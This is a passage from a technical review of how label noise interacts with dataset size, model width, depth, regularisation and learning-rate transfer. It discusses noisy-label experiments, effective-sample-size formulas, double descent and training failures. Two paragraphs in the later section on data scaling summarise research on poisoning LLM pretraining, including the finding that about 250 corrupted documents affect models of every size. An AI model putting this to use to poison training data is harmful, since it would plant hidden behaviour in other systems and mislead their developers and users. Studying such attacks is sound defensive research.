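| Add 33,333 wrongly labelled images | 83,333 | 50,000 | 33,333 | 40% |
| Remove 20,000 images | 30,000 | 30,000 | 0 | 0% |

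"More noise" can therefore mean fewer correct labels or a larger dataset. If a network does worse after correct labels are replaced with wrong ones, the cause may be the wrong labels themselves or the loss of correct ones. Training the network on only the 30,000 clean images would separate these causes.

Khan and Misri (2026) report the runs needed for such a comparison in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*. They fine-tuned a pretrained text classifier with about 395 million parameters to choose among named options, such as the right department for a support ticket. It reached 86.9% accuracy with 2,818 clean examples and 78.1% when 1,103 of them had random wrong labels, which left 1,715 correct ones. With only 1,413 clean examples, it reached 84.8%. The missing correct labels therefore explain at most about 2 points of the drop, and the wrong labels explain the other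 7 or so.

This estimate comes from a single noisy run. It may also not apply to networks trained from scratch, which need more examples than the pretrained classifier, which reached 74.3% with just 143.

When the number of epochs is fixed, a larger dataset also gives a network more training updates. Over four epochs, the classifier received 12 updates with 143 examples and 160 with the full dataset. When Khan and Misri trained on the 143 examples for 54 epochs, or about 160 updates, accuracy rose only to 76.2%, closing 15% of the gap to the full dataset. The gain was small enough to be due to chance, so most of the benefit of more data probably came from the examples themselves.

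### Adding wrong labels to correct ones

Rolnick and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that earlier experimenters had removed correct labels whenever they raised the noise rate. They instead added randomly labelled examples to a fixed set of correct ones. On CIFAR-10, a 101-layer residual network still reached 85% accuracy with ten random labels for every clean one. On ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, an 18-layer network trained with five random labels per clean one included the true class in its top five guesses 70% of the time.

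They then varied the number of clean labels. To reach 90% on MNIST, a convolutional network needed about 2,000 clean labels when each came with 10 random ones (22,000 examples in total), and about 10,000 when each came with 50 (510,000 in total). Across all settings, the required number of clean labels grew slightly faster than the ratio of random to clean labels. Above that number, accuracy levelled off at a similar value whatever the noise rate.

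Rolnick and colleagues concluded that losing correct labels does more damage than gaining wrong ones. Khan and Misri's results suggest the opposite, but their classifier was pretrained and had nearly all the correct labels it could use. Which change does more damage probably depends on how close the number of correct labels is to the number the network needs.

Most of the randomly labelled examples were repeats of images that also appeared with their correct label, so a network could in principle have found an image's true class by counting its labels, as it can when noise changes with every epoch. To check this, Rolnick and colleagues took 2,500 clean MNIST images and put the random labels either on the same images or on new ones, and the results were almost identical.

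Randomly labelled images from CIFAR-100 lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 half as much as randomly labelled CIFAR-10 images, and images of pure static did not lower it at all. Counts of wrong labels are therefore comparable between datasets only if the mislabelled inputs are similar.

Larger networks lost accuracy more slowly in these experiments, which added incorrect labels without removing any correct ones. This is evidence that larger networks tolerate added errors better, but it doesn't show whether they also cope better when errors replace correct labels.

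### Keeping exposure to correct labels constant

*Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* compares two ways of setting the training budget when labels are noisy. In most of its experiments, training gets longer as noise increases. If there are r wrong labels for every correct one, the noise rate is r/(1 + r), and the network trains 1 + r times as long, so it processes as many correct labels as in the clean run. In the other experiments, the training budget stays fixed, so wrong labels replace correct ones.

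The table gives test accuracy in per cent. The CIFAR models are 18-layer residual networks. The ImageNet models are vision transformers with 86 million parameters, trained on 10, 100 or all 1,000 classes.

| Noise rate | CIFAR-10, longer training | CIFAR-100, longer training | ImageNet-10, longer training | ImageNet-100, longer training | ImageNet-1000, longer training | ImageNet-1000, fixed budget |
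|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.3 | 79.0 | 62.3 | 64.5 | 73.8 | 73.8 |
| 9% | 95.1 | 77.3 | 62.5 | 63.4 | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| 23% | 90.2 | 67.7 | 58.9 | 57.6 | 73.6 | 72.3 |
| 33% | 89.2 | 63.7 | 54.6 | 57.2 | 73.7 | 71.9 |
| 50% | 85.4 | 61.7 | 50.8 | 45.9 | 74.8 | 71.1 |

On the full ImageNet, equal shares of correct and wrong labels raised accuracy from 73.8% to 74.8% with longer training but lowered it to 71.1% with a fixed budget. The two designs thus differed by 3.7 points, more than the apparent effect of noise in either one. Neither design isolates the effect of noise. The longer run had 600 epochs against 300 for the clean one, and a clean run of 600 epochs might have scored above 74.8%. The fixed-budget run used correct labels only half as often as the clean run, so a clean run of 150 epochs would be a useful comparison.

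It is also unclear whether each image kept the same wrong label throughout training. The paper calls the errors dynamic, which suggests that they were redrawn. If they were redrawn every epoch, each image would have had its correct label in about 300 of the 600 epochs. But the fixed-budget network reached 66.9% training accuracy at 50% noise, and no network could match redrawn labels more than half the time. Either the experimenters measured accuracy against the correct labels, or the noise was fixed and the network had memorised at least a third of the wrong labels.

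The paper attributes the robustness on the full ImageNet to the amount of correct data. The comparison with the smaller subsets is weak evidence for this, because the subsets have fewer classes as well as fewer images. ImageNet has about 1,300 images per class, so all three datasets have roughly the same number of examples of each class.

The number of classes matters because symmetric noise spreads the wrong labels over all of them. At 50% noise, the correct label is 9 times as common as any particular wrong one with 10 classes, and 999 times as common with 1,000. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each have 50,000 training images, but accuracy fell more on CIFAR-100, perhaps because it has only 500 images per class. The paper acknowledges that it cannot separate the number of classes from dataset size and model capacity.

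The subsets also seem to have received less training than intended. To keep training stable at high noise, the experimenters used larger batches and cut the number of epochs in proportion. But a larger batch reduces only the number of updates in an epoch, not the number of images. If the listed settings are accurate, ImageNet-100 was trained for 150 epochs at 50% noise, so each image appeared with its correct label about 75 times, compared with 300 in the clean run, and the network received an eighth as many updates. This could account for much of the 19-point drop on ImageNet-100. It can't account for the 8-point drop on ImageNet-10 at 33% noise, where the batch size stayed the same and training was longer, as planned.

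Longer training helped GPT-2 only a little. With half of the target tokens wrong, its loss on clean text still rose from 2.87 to 3.59 nats per token, compared with 3.65 on a fixed training budget. Most of the rise occurs because training on noisy targets makes the model less confident, and more data cannot prevent this. Lower confidence does not reduce ImageNet accuracy, which depends only on which class the model ranks first.

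Image generators are an extreme case. The experimenters trained diffusion models to draw a requested CIFAR-10 class, and a separate classifier judged whether each picture matched. The match rate fell from 94.1% to 40.6% at 50% noise, even with longer training. Half of the training images under each label showed a different class, so a model that learned the noisy data perfectly would have scored only about 47%.

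The paper tests one model size per task, so these results don't show how size affects robustness. They do show that a larger model given more training or more data could be more robust to noise for reasons unrelated to its size.

### How many clean labels a noisy dataset is worth

In the simplest case, with two classes and random flips, a formula converts noisy examples into an equivalent number of clean ones. Code the classes as +1 and −1. Flips at rate η shrink the average label of any group of similar inputs by a factor of 1 − 2η. Dividing by 1 − 2η restores the average but also magnifies its random error, multiplying the variance by 1/(1 − 2η)². Variance falls in proportion to the number of examples, so D noisy examples are worth about

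D_eff = D(1 − 2η)²

clean ones. At η = 0.2, this leaves 36%. A dataset of 50,000 examples is then worth 18,000 clean ones, even though 40,000 of its labels are correct, because nobody knows which 40,000. At η = 0.4 it is worth only 2,000.

In *Scaling Laws Revisited*, Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025) state that this result assumes two classes, labels that are all equally likely to flip whatever the input, and training with a loss corrected for the noise, which requires knowing η. The formula describes how fast errors shrink with more data, but does not cover networks that memorise individual labels. It does not include model size, so at a given noise rate it reduces every model's effective dataset size by the same factor.

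For K classes, Xu, James and Ryu (2026), in *From Theory to Decision Rule*, use the share of information about the true class that survives the noise. For equally common classes and symmetric noise, this share is

λ = 1 − h(η)/log₂ K,

where h(η) is the information needed to specify the noise in one label, in bits. At 20% noise, λ is 28% for two classes, 59% for ten and 73% for a thousand. The two-class value differs from 36% because information and variance are different measures.

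The formula fits Rolnick and colleagues' MNIST results surprisingly well. Models trained on their datasets of 22,000 and 510,000 examples both reached 90% accuracy. The second dataset is 23 times larger, but after accounting for noise, the formula makes the two equivalent to similar numbers of clean labels, about 290 and 360.

It fits less well in Xu and colleagues' own experiments on detecting cancer in images of lymph-node tissue. They measured AUC, the probability that a network ranks a random cancerous image above a random healthy one. A network trained on 50,000 images with 27.2% of the labels flipped at random, plus 10 images with expert labels, reached an AUC of 0.946. With expert labels alone, it reached 0.936 from 1,000 images and 0.970 from 5,000. The noisy dataset was therefore worth between 1,000 and 5,000 clean labels, whereas λ implies 7,800 and D(1 − 2η)² implies 10,400. One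 possible reason is that the team used an ordinary loss with no correction for noise.

Neither formula works for systematic errors. Xu and colleagues also labelled the images with BiomedCLIP, a pretrained model that matches medical images to text and was wrong equally often, on 27.2% of them. Training on 50,000 BiomedCLIP labels and 10 expert labels gave an AUC of only about 0.84, lower than training on about 100 expert labels alone. With 5,000 expert labels, AUC fell from 0.970 to 0.954 when the team added 1,000 BiomedCLIP labels and to 0.874 when they added 50,000, because the network learned BiomedCLIP's mistakes more thoroughly as it trained on more of its labels.

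Network size made little difference to this limit. Six networks with 8 to 89 million parameters, trained mostly on the machine labels, all ended with an AUC between 0.841 and 0.865. A larger network can't exceed the quality of its labels if it reproduces their systematic errors.

Subramanyam and colleagues tested how noise affects language models by training on 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion tokens. They corrupted up to half of the passages, replacing half of the tokens in each with random ones. They describe the loss with

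L = A/N^α + B/(D^β · Q^γ) + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of tokens, Q the share of clean passages, and the other letters are constants. The fitted γ was about 0.40, which they read as a sign that models are much more robust than theory predicts.

That reading overstates the robustness. Since D^β · Q^γ = (D · Q^(γ/β))^β, the effective amount of data is D · Q^(γ/β). β was also about 0.40, so γ/β is about 1, and corrupting 20% of the passages had about the same effect as deleting them. The two-class formula would reduce the effective amount of data far more, by 64%, but the comparison is loose because a passage with random tokens is not the same as an ordinary input with a wrong label.

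### When more data hurts

Adding examples can raise a network's test error even if the noise rate stays the same. Test error tends to peak where effective model complexity (EMC) equals the number of training examples, so enlarging the dataset moves the peak to larger models. A network that easily fit the old dataset may only just fit the new one, which puts it near the peak.

Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, worked this out for the same kind of linear regression that explains the peak over model size, here with d features and label noise of variance σ². If the squares of the true coefficients sum to 1, the error beyond the unavoidable minimum is approximately

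(1 − n/d) + σ² · n/(d − n) if n < d, and σ² · d/(n − d) if n > d.

The part of the error without σ² comes from the pattern the model has not yet learned, and it shrinks as examples are added. The part with σ² comes from the noise the model has fit, and it grows until n = d. The table gives the error for 1,000 features.

| Examples | Error with σ = 0.1 | Error with σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.51 | 0.75 |
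| 900 | 0.19 | 2.35 |
| 990 | 1.00 | 24.8 |
| 1,100 | 0.10 | 2.50 |
| 2,000 | 0.01 | 0.25 |

Below the peak, error is lowest at n = d(1 − σ), so adding data starts to increase error at 900 examples with the weaker noise and at 500 with the stronger. When n is just below d, a new example is almost a combination of the earlier ones. To match the new label exactly, the model must put a very large coefficient on the small component left over, which makes its predictions worse on other inputs.

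Nakkiran and colleagues found related effects in neural networks. They trained five-layer convolutional networks of many widths on parts of CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise. Quadrupling the data helped the narrow and wide networks but not those near the interpolation threshold. With no added noise, some German-to-English translation models did worse when trained on 18,000 sentences than on 4,000. When the researchers stopped each run at its best point, they never saw more data hurt performance, though they knew of no reason it couldn't.

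Dataset size can reverse a comparison between model sizes. Suppose one network can fit at most 50,000 noisy examples and a larger one at most 100,000. On a dataset of 50,000, the smaller network is at its peak error and the larger one is past it. On a dataset of 100,000 with the same noise rate, the larger network is at its peak and may do worse than the smaller one.

At the same noise rate, adding mislabeled examples moves the threshold further than replacing correct labels with wrong ones. Both reduce the number of examples a network can fit, but adding examples also enlarges the dataset it has to fit. Two experimenters who each report 40% noise could therefore find the peak at different widths. Dataset size also matters in Xue and colleagues' theory, where the effect of extra width depends on the ratio of noise to sample size.

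### Larger models usually get more data

Language-model developers often choose the amount of training text to suit the model's size. Under the widely used "Chinchilla" recipe, which is designed to minimize loss for a given amount of compute, a model is trained on roughly 20 tokens per parameter. The next table shows the result for two models, assuming documents of 1,000 tokens each.

| | 1 billion parameters | 10 billion parameters |
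|---|---|---|
| Training documents | 20 million | 200 million |
| Good documents if 1% are bad | 19.8 million | 198 million |
| Bad documents if 1% are bad | 200,000 | 2 million |
| Noise rate if 200,000 are bad | 1% | 0.1% |

Suppose the larger model trains on ten times as many documents as the smaller one. If the noise rate is the same for both, the larger model sees ten times as many good documents and ten times as many bad ones. If the number of bad documents is the same, the larger model's noise rate is a tenth of the smaller model's. The two models can't match on both measures, so a comparison of their robustness has to define "the same amount of noise."

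According to the loss formula fitted by Subramanyam and colleagues, corrupting 20% of the passages raises the loss by 0.092 nats with 100 million tokens, 0.037 with 1 billion and 0.015 with 10 billion. All their language models had the same number of parameters. If an experimenter had enlarged the model along with the dataset, the penalty could have shrunk sixfold with no contribution from model size. The formula assumes that model size and noise affect the loss separately, which experiments with a single model size can't test.

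In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on compute-optimal datasets of 6 to 260 billion tokens, each containing 250 deliberately corrupted documents. These documents had a similar effect at every model size, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

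The same number of bad documents affected all the models in that study equally, even though bad text made up a much smaller share of the larger models' training data. The larger models were therefore equally vulnerable by count but more vulnerable by rate. The main comparison could mean that clean data offers no protection, or that it offers some protection but larger models learn more from each bad document. The result may not apply to random errors, which partly cancel out, because deliberately corrupted documents all push the model in the same direction.

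*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) instead sets the share of corrupted tokens and compares each model with a clean one of the same architecture, token budget and training schedule. It reports that sensitivity to the corruption depends on training progress as well as model size. A comparison between sizes could therefore change with when in training the experimenter makes it, even at equal noise rates.

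Whether a fixed rate or a fixed count is more realistic depends on where the errors come from. If annotators mislabel 5% of examples, a larger dataset contains proportionally more mistakes. But a false claim that appears on a few hundred web pages will still appear on only a few hundred after a developer adds text from other sources.

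## Learning rate, regularisation and unequal tuning

Experimenters often train every model size with the same learning rate, batch size and regularisation so that only size differs, but these settings may suit one size better than another. The best settings also change with the amount of label noise, so the mismatch can affect both a model's accuracy and how much it drops as noise increases.

### How a shared setting can create an effect of size

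Suppose a network loses k² points of accuracy when its learning rate is k doublings or halvings away from the best value. With clean labels, the best rate is 0.1 for a small network and 0.05 for a large one. Label noise halves both best rates and lowers each network's accuracy by 5 points even with perfect tuning. The table shows the accuracy drop an experimenter would measure.

| Learning rate | Drop, small network | Drop, large network |
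|---|---|---|
| 0.1 for every run | 6 points | 8 points |
| 0.05 for every run | 4 points | 6 points |
| 0.025 for every run | 2 points | 4 points |
| Best rate for each size and noise rate | 5 points | 5 points |

In this example, the large network's best learning rate is half the small network's. The two are equally robust when each is tuned, but the large one looks 2 points worse at every shared rate, so no single rate removes the bias. If its best rate were instead twice the small network's, it would look 2 points better at every shared rate.

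Tuning each network on clean labels alone would give both a drop of 6 points, which is at least a fair comparison, but only because noise halves the best learning rate for both. If noise moved one network's best rate further than the other's, tuning on clean labels would also bias the comparison.

### Learning rate, batch size and width

Park, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2019), in *The Effect of Network Width on Stochastic Gradient Descent and Generalization*, measured how the best settings of stochastic gradient descent (SGD) change with width. Because SGD uses random batches, its steps vary even when every label is correct. The strength of this randomness is the noise scale,

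g = εN / [B(1 − m)],

where ε is the learning rate, N the number of training examples, B the batch size and m the momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. A moderate amount of this randomness acts as regularisation.

The team trained fully connected, convolutional and residual networks of several widths on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 20 runs per setting. They searched for the best noise scale, g, by varying the batch size and, separately, the learning rate, and the two searches agreed. In networks without batch normalisation, the best g, divided by the square of the typical size of the initial weights, was proportional to width.

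Whether a shared learning rate and batch size are fair to networks of every width can depend on how the experimenter initialises the weights. In the standard scheme, wider layers start with smaller weights, and the best ratio of learning rate to batch size is the same at every width. In the "neural tangent kernel" scheme, the weights start at the same size at every width, and the network rescales each layer's output instead. The best ratio then grows in proportion to width, so a network four times as wide needs a batch a quarter of the size at the same learning rate.

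Even in the standard scheme, a shared learning rate stops working at some width, because the highest stable rate falls as networks get wider. Park and colleagues trained their narrower residual networks on CIFAR-10 at a rate of 0.0025, but halved it for the two widest because training failed so often. They could compensate with smaller batches. Lowering the rate without changing the batch size would have given the wide networks too little randomness.

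In Park and colleagues' experiments, wider networks always reached a higher best accuracy, but all widths had similar accuracy at any fixed normalised noise scale below the best one. Wider networks did better mostly because they tolerated more randomness before accuracy fell, so using the same low noise scale for all sizes could hide their advantage. Park and colleagues added no label noise and used no weight decay in their main runs. With batch normalisation, the trend held for residual networks but was much weaker for convolutional ones.

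They also suggest that each type of network may have a critical width. Beyond it, even batches of one example at the highest stable learning rate would provide too little randomness, and accuracy would stop improving without other regularisation. They did not train networks wide enough to test this.

### How label noise changes the best settings

Rolnick and colleagues chose the learning rate separately at each noise level and found that the best rate fell as noise rose. For a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a rate of 1 was best with clean labels but unstable with noisy ones. On MNIST, increasing the batch size from 32 to 256 made a small network more robust.

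They attribute both results to label noise reducing the effective batch size. Gradients from wrong labels point in different directions and roughly cancel, which leaves a weaker signal. Early in training, symmetric noise multiplies the average gradient by about 1 − ηK/(K − 1), or 0.56 for ten classes at η = 0.4. The random error of a batch average is inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size. If single-example gradients vary as much as before, the batch must therefore be 1/0.56², or about 3.2, times as large to restore the original ratio of signal to random error.

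By contrast, *Unleashing the Potential of Regularization Strategies in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2023) reports that a network trained at a constant learning rate of 0.1 fitted correct labels better than wrong ones, whereas at 0.001 it fitted the wrong ones faster. The paper recommends keeping the rate high until the training loss levels off, then cutting it to 1% of its initial value.

The two findings probably concern different problems. Rolnick and colleagues mixed a fixed set of correct labels with many more random ones, so the signal was weak and hard to learn, and a low learning rate helped. When the signal is easy to learn and the risk is memorisation, a high learning rate keeps the network from fitting individual wrong labels. Larger networks usually memorise in fewer epochs, so they may benefit more from a high rate than small ones do, but neither paper tested this.

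The best amount of regularisation depends on noise too. An ℓ2 penalty adds λ times the sum of the squared parameters to the training loss. It has much the same effect as weight decay under ordinary SGD, and linear regression with this penalty is called ridge regression. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, show that for d independent Gaussian features of equal variance, the best penalty is

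λ = dσ²/‖β‖²,

where σ² is the variance of the label noise and ‖β‖² the sum of the squared true coefficients. With 500 features and ‖β‖² = 1, the best penalty is 5 at σ = 0.1 and 125 at σ = 0.5. A penalty tuned at the lower noise level would be 25 times too weak at the higher one. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019) gives the equivalent formula for very large numbers of features and examples.

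### Tuning the penalty at each size

Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues proved that a well-chosen penalty can prevent larger models from doing worse. In their setting, the inputs have many independent Gaussian features, and a model of size d sees d random combinations of them. With the best ridge penalty for each d, expected test error never increases with d, so the double descent peak disappears. This holds for any linear pattern, number of examples and level of noise. The penalty discourages the extreme coefficients that cause the peak and leaves some of the noise unfitted.

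The team also trained five-layer convolutional networks of many widths on CIFAR-100 for a million steps each, without adding label noise. Weakly regularised networks showed double descent. When weight decay was tuned separately for each width, test error mostly fell as width grew. No single weight decay value was best for all widths.

In *Dropout Drops Double Descent*, Yang and Suzuki (2023) got a similar result with added label noise. They used the same family of networks and placed a dropout layer, which randomly switches off units during training, before the final layer. At a suitable dropout rate, the peak disappeared on CIFAR-10 even with 20% wrong labels. An experimenter who used no dropout would have concluded that networks near the threshold were especially sensitive to label noise.

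Tuning doesn't always make larger models at least as good as smaller ones. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* includes an example in which tuned ridge regression has the lowest error when there are about as many features as examples, and higher error for larger models. This probably differs from the result proved by Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues because of what the extra features contribute. In their proof, each random combination captures the same share of the pattern on average. If later features capture little of the pattern, a larger model has more coefficients to estimate for almost no gain.

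A single penalty can also fail when some inputs have noisier labels than others. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues constructed a case with two possible inputs, one that makes up 98% of the data and always has the label 1, and another whose label is randomly 20 or −20. The noisy input needs a strong penalty and the clean one a weak penalty. Even with the best single penalty, expected error is slightly higher with two training examples than with one. The example concerns dataset size, but asymmetric noise that affects only some classes could cause the same conflict in a comparison of model sizes.

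### The rise in error at large widths

Xue and colleagues found that test loss can rise again in very wide networks, well beyond the double descent peak. They call this the final ascent. They trained 34-layer residual networks (ResNet34s) of many widths on CIFAR-10 with 20% symmetric noise. At a weight decay of 0.0005, test loss followed ordinary double descent. At 0.001, it rose again at the largest widths. Each network in this comparison trained on only a fifth of the dataset, because the team split the data to measure how much predictions varied with the training set.

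Three other factors affected the rise:

- **Type of noise.** On all of CIFAR-10 with a weight decay of 0.0005, 30% asymmetric noise was enough to cause it, but 40% symmetric noise was not.
- **Amount of data.** At 60% noise and a weight decay of 0.001, it appeared with a twentieth of MNIST or CIFAR-10. It did not appear with half of MNIST or a fifth of CIFAR-10.
- **Training methods designed for noisy labels.** With early-learning regularisation (ELR), which discourages a network from abandoning its earlier predictions, the rise appeared on all of CIFAR-10 at 40% symmetric noise. Without ELR, it did not appear even at 60% with a fifth of the data.

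The comparison with ELR is confounded because the ELR networks trained for 120 epochs with an initial learning rate of 0.02, while the ordinary ones trained for 500 epochs with an initial rate of 0.1. The team took the ELR settings from the method's original paper and used them at every width.

Their explanation comes from a linear network with two layers. The first layer is random and fixed, and ridge regression trains the second. There are d input features, p hidden units and n examples, with n much larger than d. The relative width is γ = p/d, the noise-to-sample-size ratio is κ = σ²d/n, and the rescaled penalty is λ₀ = λd/n. Theorem 3.1 gives the part of the test error that comes from label noise:

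V = (κ/2) · [γ + 2λ₀ + 1 − (γ² + (3λ₀ − 2)γ + 2λ₀² + 3λ₀ + 1) / √(γ² + (2λ₀ − 2)γ + λ₀² + 2λ₀ + 1)].

This term grows with width, while the error from missing part of the pattern shrinks. Xue and colleagues conclude that an intermediate width is best when κ is large enough. κ is inversely proportional to n, so more data weakens the rise, as it did in their experiments.

### What tuning would do in the same theory

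The theorem describes a fixed penalty. What follows is a derivation from its formulas, not a result that Xue and colleagues report.

Without a penalty, the square root becomes |γ − 1| and the fraction reduces to the same value, so

V = (κ/2) · (γ + 1 − |γ − 1|) = κ · min(γ, 1).

The noise term then stops growing once there are as many hidden units as input features. For large widths with a penalty, it is close to

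V ≈ κ/(1 + λ₀/γ)².

The penalty's effect depends only on the ratio λ₀/γ, so a fixed penalty weakens as the network gets wider. At λ₀ = 0.2, it reduces the noise term by about half in the narrower network (to 0.50κ at γ = 1) but by only about 4% in the wider one (to 0.96κ at γ = 10).

The full test error is an average over the directions in which the inputs can vary. If the random first layer passes on a direction with strength s, that direction contributes

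(λ₀² + κs²)/(s + λ₀)².

The λ₀² part is the pattern the penalty suppresses, and the κs² part is the noise the model fits. The sum is smallest at λ₀ = κs, where it equals κ/(1 + κ). In a very wide network, every direction has a strength close to γ, so a penalty of about κγ is nearly ideal for all of them. The best penalty therefore grows with both width and noise.

The table gives the total error at κ = 0.5, on a scale where a model that always predicts zero has an error of 1.

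| Relative width γ | Error, penalty fixed at 0.2 | Error, penalty of 0.2γ | Error, best penalty | Best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 4.5 |
| Very large | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.33 | about 0.5γ |

With the penalty fixed at 0.2, error is lowest at a width of around 2, and wider networks do worse. Error keeps falling as width increases if each width has its best penalty. No width can get below κ/(1 + κ), or 0.33, because that is the minimum for every direction, and only very wide networks approach it.

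The derivation also shows that a stronger fixed penalty sharpens the rise in error because it helps intermediate widths but does almost nothing for the widest networks. Raising the penalty from 0.2 to 1 moves the best width from about 1.7 to 3.5 and lowers the minimum error from 0.40 to 0.36, but the error of extremely wide networks still approaches 0.50.

Simon, Karkada and colleagues (2023), in *More is Better in Modern Machine Learning*, proved more generally that in regression on random features, adding features or examples never increases test error if the experimenter tunes the ridge penalty each time, whatever the pattern or the level of noise. The proof starts from an error formula that they derived without full rigour. The formula closely matched their experiments, including some with CIFAR-10 images and only 256 training examples.

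Their definition of the penalty includes a factor equal to the number of features. Holding that penalty constant therefore makes the penalty in Xue and colleagues' notation grow with width, as in the 0.2γ column, where the rise almost vanishes. Two experimenters could both report constant regularisation and reach opposite conclusions about width because they define the penalty differently.

### How much of the rise would survive in real networks

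In the theory, tuning the penalty at each width removes the rise completely. Xue and colleagues did not tune it at each width in their neural network experiments. They compared two values of weight decay on each of MNIST and CIFAR-10 (0 and 0.001 on MNIST), and used the same learning rate and schedule for all widths within each experiment.

Their closest experiment varied weight decay in a ResNet34 of width 16 with 50% symmetric label noise. Test loss fell and then rose as weight decay increased, so an intermediate weight decay was best for this network. Repeating the search at other widths would show whether the best value grows with width and whether the widest network still does worse when its weight decay is tuned.

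The same experiment suggests that tuning weight decay might remove only part of the rise, because weight decay may be a poor substitute for the best regulariser. In the theory, training only a fraction α of the weights is equivalent to raising the penalty from λ₀ to λ₀/α. In the real network, however, training a smaller fraction of the weights gave a lower test loss than any weight decay the team tried.

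ResNets normally use batch normalisation, which makes a layer's output almost independent of the overall size of its weights. Weight decay therefore mainly affects how far each training step changes the direction of the weights. The best weight decay then depends on the learning rate, and an experimenter might need to tune both at each width.

Experiments on convolutional networks by Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues, and by Yang and Suzuki, show that tuning can remove a peak near the threshold, but they were not designed to find a rise at much larger widths. Asymmetric noise is the hardest case to predict, because regularisation limits how closely a network fits scattered mislabelled examples but gives it no way to distinguish frequent, consistent wrong labels from correct ones.

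Xue and colleagues define the rise in terms of test loss, but a rise in test loss doesn't necessarily mean a fall in clean-test accuracy. Under cross-entropy, a network's loss can increase because it becomes more confident in its wrong answers, even if it makes no more of them.

The rise could still affect a practitioner who uses a standard weight decay regardless of width. It is unclear whether the rise comes from width itself or from using the same weight decay for all widths.

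### Carrying a learning rate from small models to large ones

Tuning every size of large language model separately takes too much compute, so developers often tune a small model and use a rule to adjust its settings for larger ones. One widely used rule, maximal update parametrisation (μP), specifies how the initial weights and learning rates should change with width so that every layer keeps learning at a similar pace. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) proves that, for linear networks under μP, the best learning rate approaches a constant as width grows.

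μP was designed for width, and the best learning rate can still change with depth. In the experiments of the same paper, it appeared to fall as networks got deeper. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports that it halved, from 0.016 to 0.008, between models with 8 and 24 layers whose width grew in proportion. With a correction for depth called Depth-μP, it stayed between 0.014 and 0.016.

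Other experiments disagree about the size of the shift and the right correction:

- *Tensor Programs VI* (2023) found that the best rate for transformers, the usual design for language models, hardly depended on depth in the middle of training. By the end, it fell roughly as one over the square root of the number of layers. The paper doubts that any rule will work robustly for transformers.
- *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) found that, without any correction, the best rate changed less with depth than with width.
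- *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) found that a correction in the style of Depth-μP itself moved the best rate in transformers, whereas another rule, CompleteP, kept it stable.

Researchers are still working on learning rate transfer. *Learning Rate Transfer and Feature Learning Across Depth for Constrained Spectral Optimizers*, from November 2026, extends CompleteP to another optimiser.

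Learning-rate transfer across width is also less certain than it once seemed. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) found that μP's assumptions hold only briefly at the start of language-model training, and that weight decay keeps the updates comparable across widths for the rest of it. *Robust Layerwise Scaling Rules by Proper Weight Decay Tuning* (2025) adjusted weight decay for width, which made both the best learning rate and the best weight decay transfer.

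Training larger models for longer adds a further complication. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) reports that, for models trained on 20 tokens per parameter under μP with the usual weight decay rule, the best learning rate drifted downwards as width grew. Reducing weight decay with the square of the width made the drift smaller, but the paper notes that no basic principle requires this choice.

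### Noise and failed pretraining runs

These doubts apply to the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, who found that deeper language models fail more often when their training text contains random tokens. They used μP to transfer a peak learning rate of 0.0185 across models with about 0.5 to 5.2 billion parameters, and did not tune the learning rate or any other setting separately for each size. Each run lasted 20,000 steps, less than one epoch.

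Zhang and colleagues inserted random tokens drawn from a set of only five to make failures common enough to count. Noise from a larger set caused fewer failures, which may explain why Ru and colleagues, who drew from the whole vocabulary, saw none. When Zhang and colleagues increased width and depth together, larger models failed more often at the same noise rate. Their separate tests of width and depth suggest that depth is the main cause.

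Alternatively, the learning rate may have been too high for the deep models. If the best rate falls as one over the square root of depth, a rate that suits a 5-layer model is about 2.6 times too high for a 35-layer one. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023) reports that, on ordinary data, the harm from a badly chosen learning rate grew faster with depth than with width. μP kept the best rate steady but did not reduce this sensitivity.

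Zhang and colleagues trained every model on clean text with the same settings, and none of the 20 runs at any size failed. The learning rate alone therefore did not cause the failures under label noise.

Their other reply is based on attention logits, the scores that a transformer uses to decide how much each token draws on every other token. Very large logits make the model attend to single tokens and can destabilise training. When the team raised the learning rate on clean text until training failed, the largest logit at step 1,000 was above about 4,000 in every failed run. In the noisy runs, failures began in settings where the largest logit exceeded about 1,800, and it never reached 4,000. The parameters were also smaller in noisy failures than in failures from a high learning rate.

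This is good evidence that noise causes a different kind of failure, but it doesn't settle the question of depth. The team checked the logits in models with 10 or 15 layers, not in those with 25 or 35, where a badly matched learning rate is most likely. A high rate could also make a model less tolerant of noise without causing failures on clean text or pushing the logits to 4,000. Both replies show that the learning rate isn't the only cause, but it could still contribute.

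The noise experiments may have used a learning rate near the limit at which training fails. In the 10-layer model, clean runs began to fail at learning rates between about 0.03 and 0.05, less than three times the rate used in the noise experiments. If the limit also falls with the square root of depth, it would be nearly halved at 35 layers. The clean runs show that the 35-layer model had not clearly crossed its limit, but it could have been close enough for a little noise to make a difference.

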